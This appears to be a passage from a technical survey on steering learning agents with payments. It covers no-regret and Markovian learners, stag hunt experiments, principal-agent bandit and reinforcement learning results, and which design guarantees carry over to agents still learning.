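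Steering players in games with several moves is harder if the designer sees only the moves they make, and not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. In some games, a fixed cap on the payment in each round is then too low to steer them. The designer can still succeed if the cap can grow in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds, but average payments shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/8). Reducing them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the designer sees complete strategies.

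Some equilibria require players to randomise. To steer players to one of these, the designer may also have to recommend moves. If the designer sees the players' complete strategies and can recommend moves, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering the players towards it, at a rate of T^(−1/6).

### Learners with an unknown update rule

Huang and colleagues instead assume that the agents are Markovian, in the sense that an agent's next policy depends only on the current policies and rewards, not on earlier experience. To support this assumption, they cite evidence that people rely too heavily on recent events. The designer knows the game and has a finite list of possible update rules that includes the true one. It can simulate every rule on the list, but has only one run of T steps with the real agents.

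The bonuses are non-negative and each has an upper limit, but there is no cap on total spending. The designer maximises β times its payoff from the agents' final policies, minus total payments. It can base its strategy on everything it has seen so far, so it can test the agents early and adjust the bonuses later. An optimal strategy is efficient, meaning that no other strategy does better on payments or final payoff under one update rule without doing worse on the other measure or under another rule.

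Steering is not always possible, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is possible for agents that use natural policy gradient, a common method that raises the probability of actions with above-average value. The designer can bring these agents as close as it likes to a target policy if every action has a positive probability at the start and if T and the limit on bonuses are large enough. When there are several possible learning rules, steering is also possible if the designer can identify the true one early enough.

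In the stag hunt, such learners need only temporary payments. Once both players hunt with a probability above two thirds, that probability keeps rising even if the designer stops paying. This is consistent with the result that a fixed total budget fails, because no-regret learners may return to the bad equilibrium as soon as the payments stop.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on the stag hunt with learners whose average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. A run succeeded if the final payoff was within 0.01 of the best possible.

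| Strategy | Success at rate 0.7 | Payments at rate 0.7 | Success at rate 1.0 | Payments at rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for rate 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for rate 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to what it observes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Adapting reduces payments by about a quarter when the agents learn quickly, but the strategy designed for slow learners is more reliable. A designer who cares mainly about the outcome would do better to assume the slower learning rate.

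Early testing is more valuable when agents differ in ways that affect later payments. In another experiment, some of ten agents learned more slowly when their bonuses were high, which could prolong the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. A small bonus can't distinguish the types, because they all respond to it in the same way. Deliberately chosen bonuses identified the types with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random ones took more than 300.

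The designer does not always need to see the agents' policies. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the designer's strategy, based only on their recent moves, still led them to hunt the stag.

### When the designer is learning too

In principal-agent bandits, the designer must also learn which actions are worth paying for. A bandit problem has only one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. The designer has no fixed budget, but payments reduce its payoff. The guarantees limit the designer's regret instead of the agent's.

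*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) assumes an agent that knows its own average rewards and always takes the best immediate offer. The paper notes that a single agent that is still learning would be much harder to deal with. Its choices change as it learns, and it may try to influence later offers.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) studies an agent that updates its estimates as it goes and may explore arbitrarily with some probability. If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution and the agent does not explore, the designer's regret over T rounds is at most proportional to √T. If the agent explores, the bound rises to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per round is about 0.001 without exploration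 and 0.01 with it. The bound is also T^(2/3) for an agent that does not explore if rewards depend linearly on the arms' features.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov et al., 2024) extends learning by both parties to MDPs. The designer cannot see the agent's actions, so it offers contracts that pay for outcomes. The method alternates between finding the agent's best policy for the current contracts and finding better contracts for the designer. It converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither party can gain by changing its plan at any point in the process. Payments again come out of the designer's payoff and have no fixed cap. The convergence result does not bound the designer's losses before the parties reach equilibrium.

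### Which guarantees carry over

Designs with a positive margin still work for a no-regret learner if the designer leaves the bonuses in place. After T episodes, the agent's average reward is within R(T)/T of the best available, so its average behaviour is a δ-optimal response with δ = R(T)/T. The bound of Wu and colleagues then guarantees the designer an average share of the optimum of at least

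1 − R(T)/(T · D)

where D is the value gap from that bound. (This extension is not from their paper.) With the bonus of 2.5 on "right" in s₂, D is 0.5. If the agent's regret averages 0.1 per episode, the designer gets at least 80% of the optimum. The Q-learner that never stops exploring loses about 0.2 per episode even after it has switched, so its bound never rises much above 60%, although the designer actually gets about 91%.

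The agent finds the split bonus sooner, but the value gap is only 0.25, so the long-run guarantee is weaker. A designer could start with the split bonus and move all of it to s₂ once the agent regularly goes right twice.

Designs that leave the agent exactly indifferent do not work on an agent that is still learning. With a bonus of exactly 2 on "right" in s₂, the Q-learner's estimate for "right" in s₀ approaches 8 from below but never exceeds it, so the agent keeps its default path. Minimal implementations and the designs from STAR and DFAR therefore need a small reserve to work on a learner. Two designs with the same posted total are also not interchangeable for a learner, even if both induce the same policy.

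If an agent eventually learns to optimise, the designer's choice of target is the same NP-hard problem as for an agent that has already finished learning. With several learners, making the target an equilibrium does not guarantee that they will reach it, because they may settle on a different equilibrium.

A posted budget also no longer limits what the designer spends over time. The path to s₅ requires posted bonuses totaling just over 2, but a no-regret learner must receive an average of at least 2 per episode to stay on it. A cumulative budget of 1,000 therefore lasts about 500 episodes, after which the agent gradually relearns its default.
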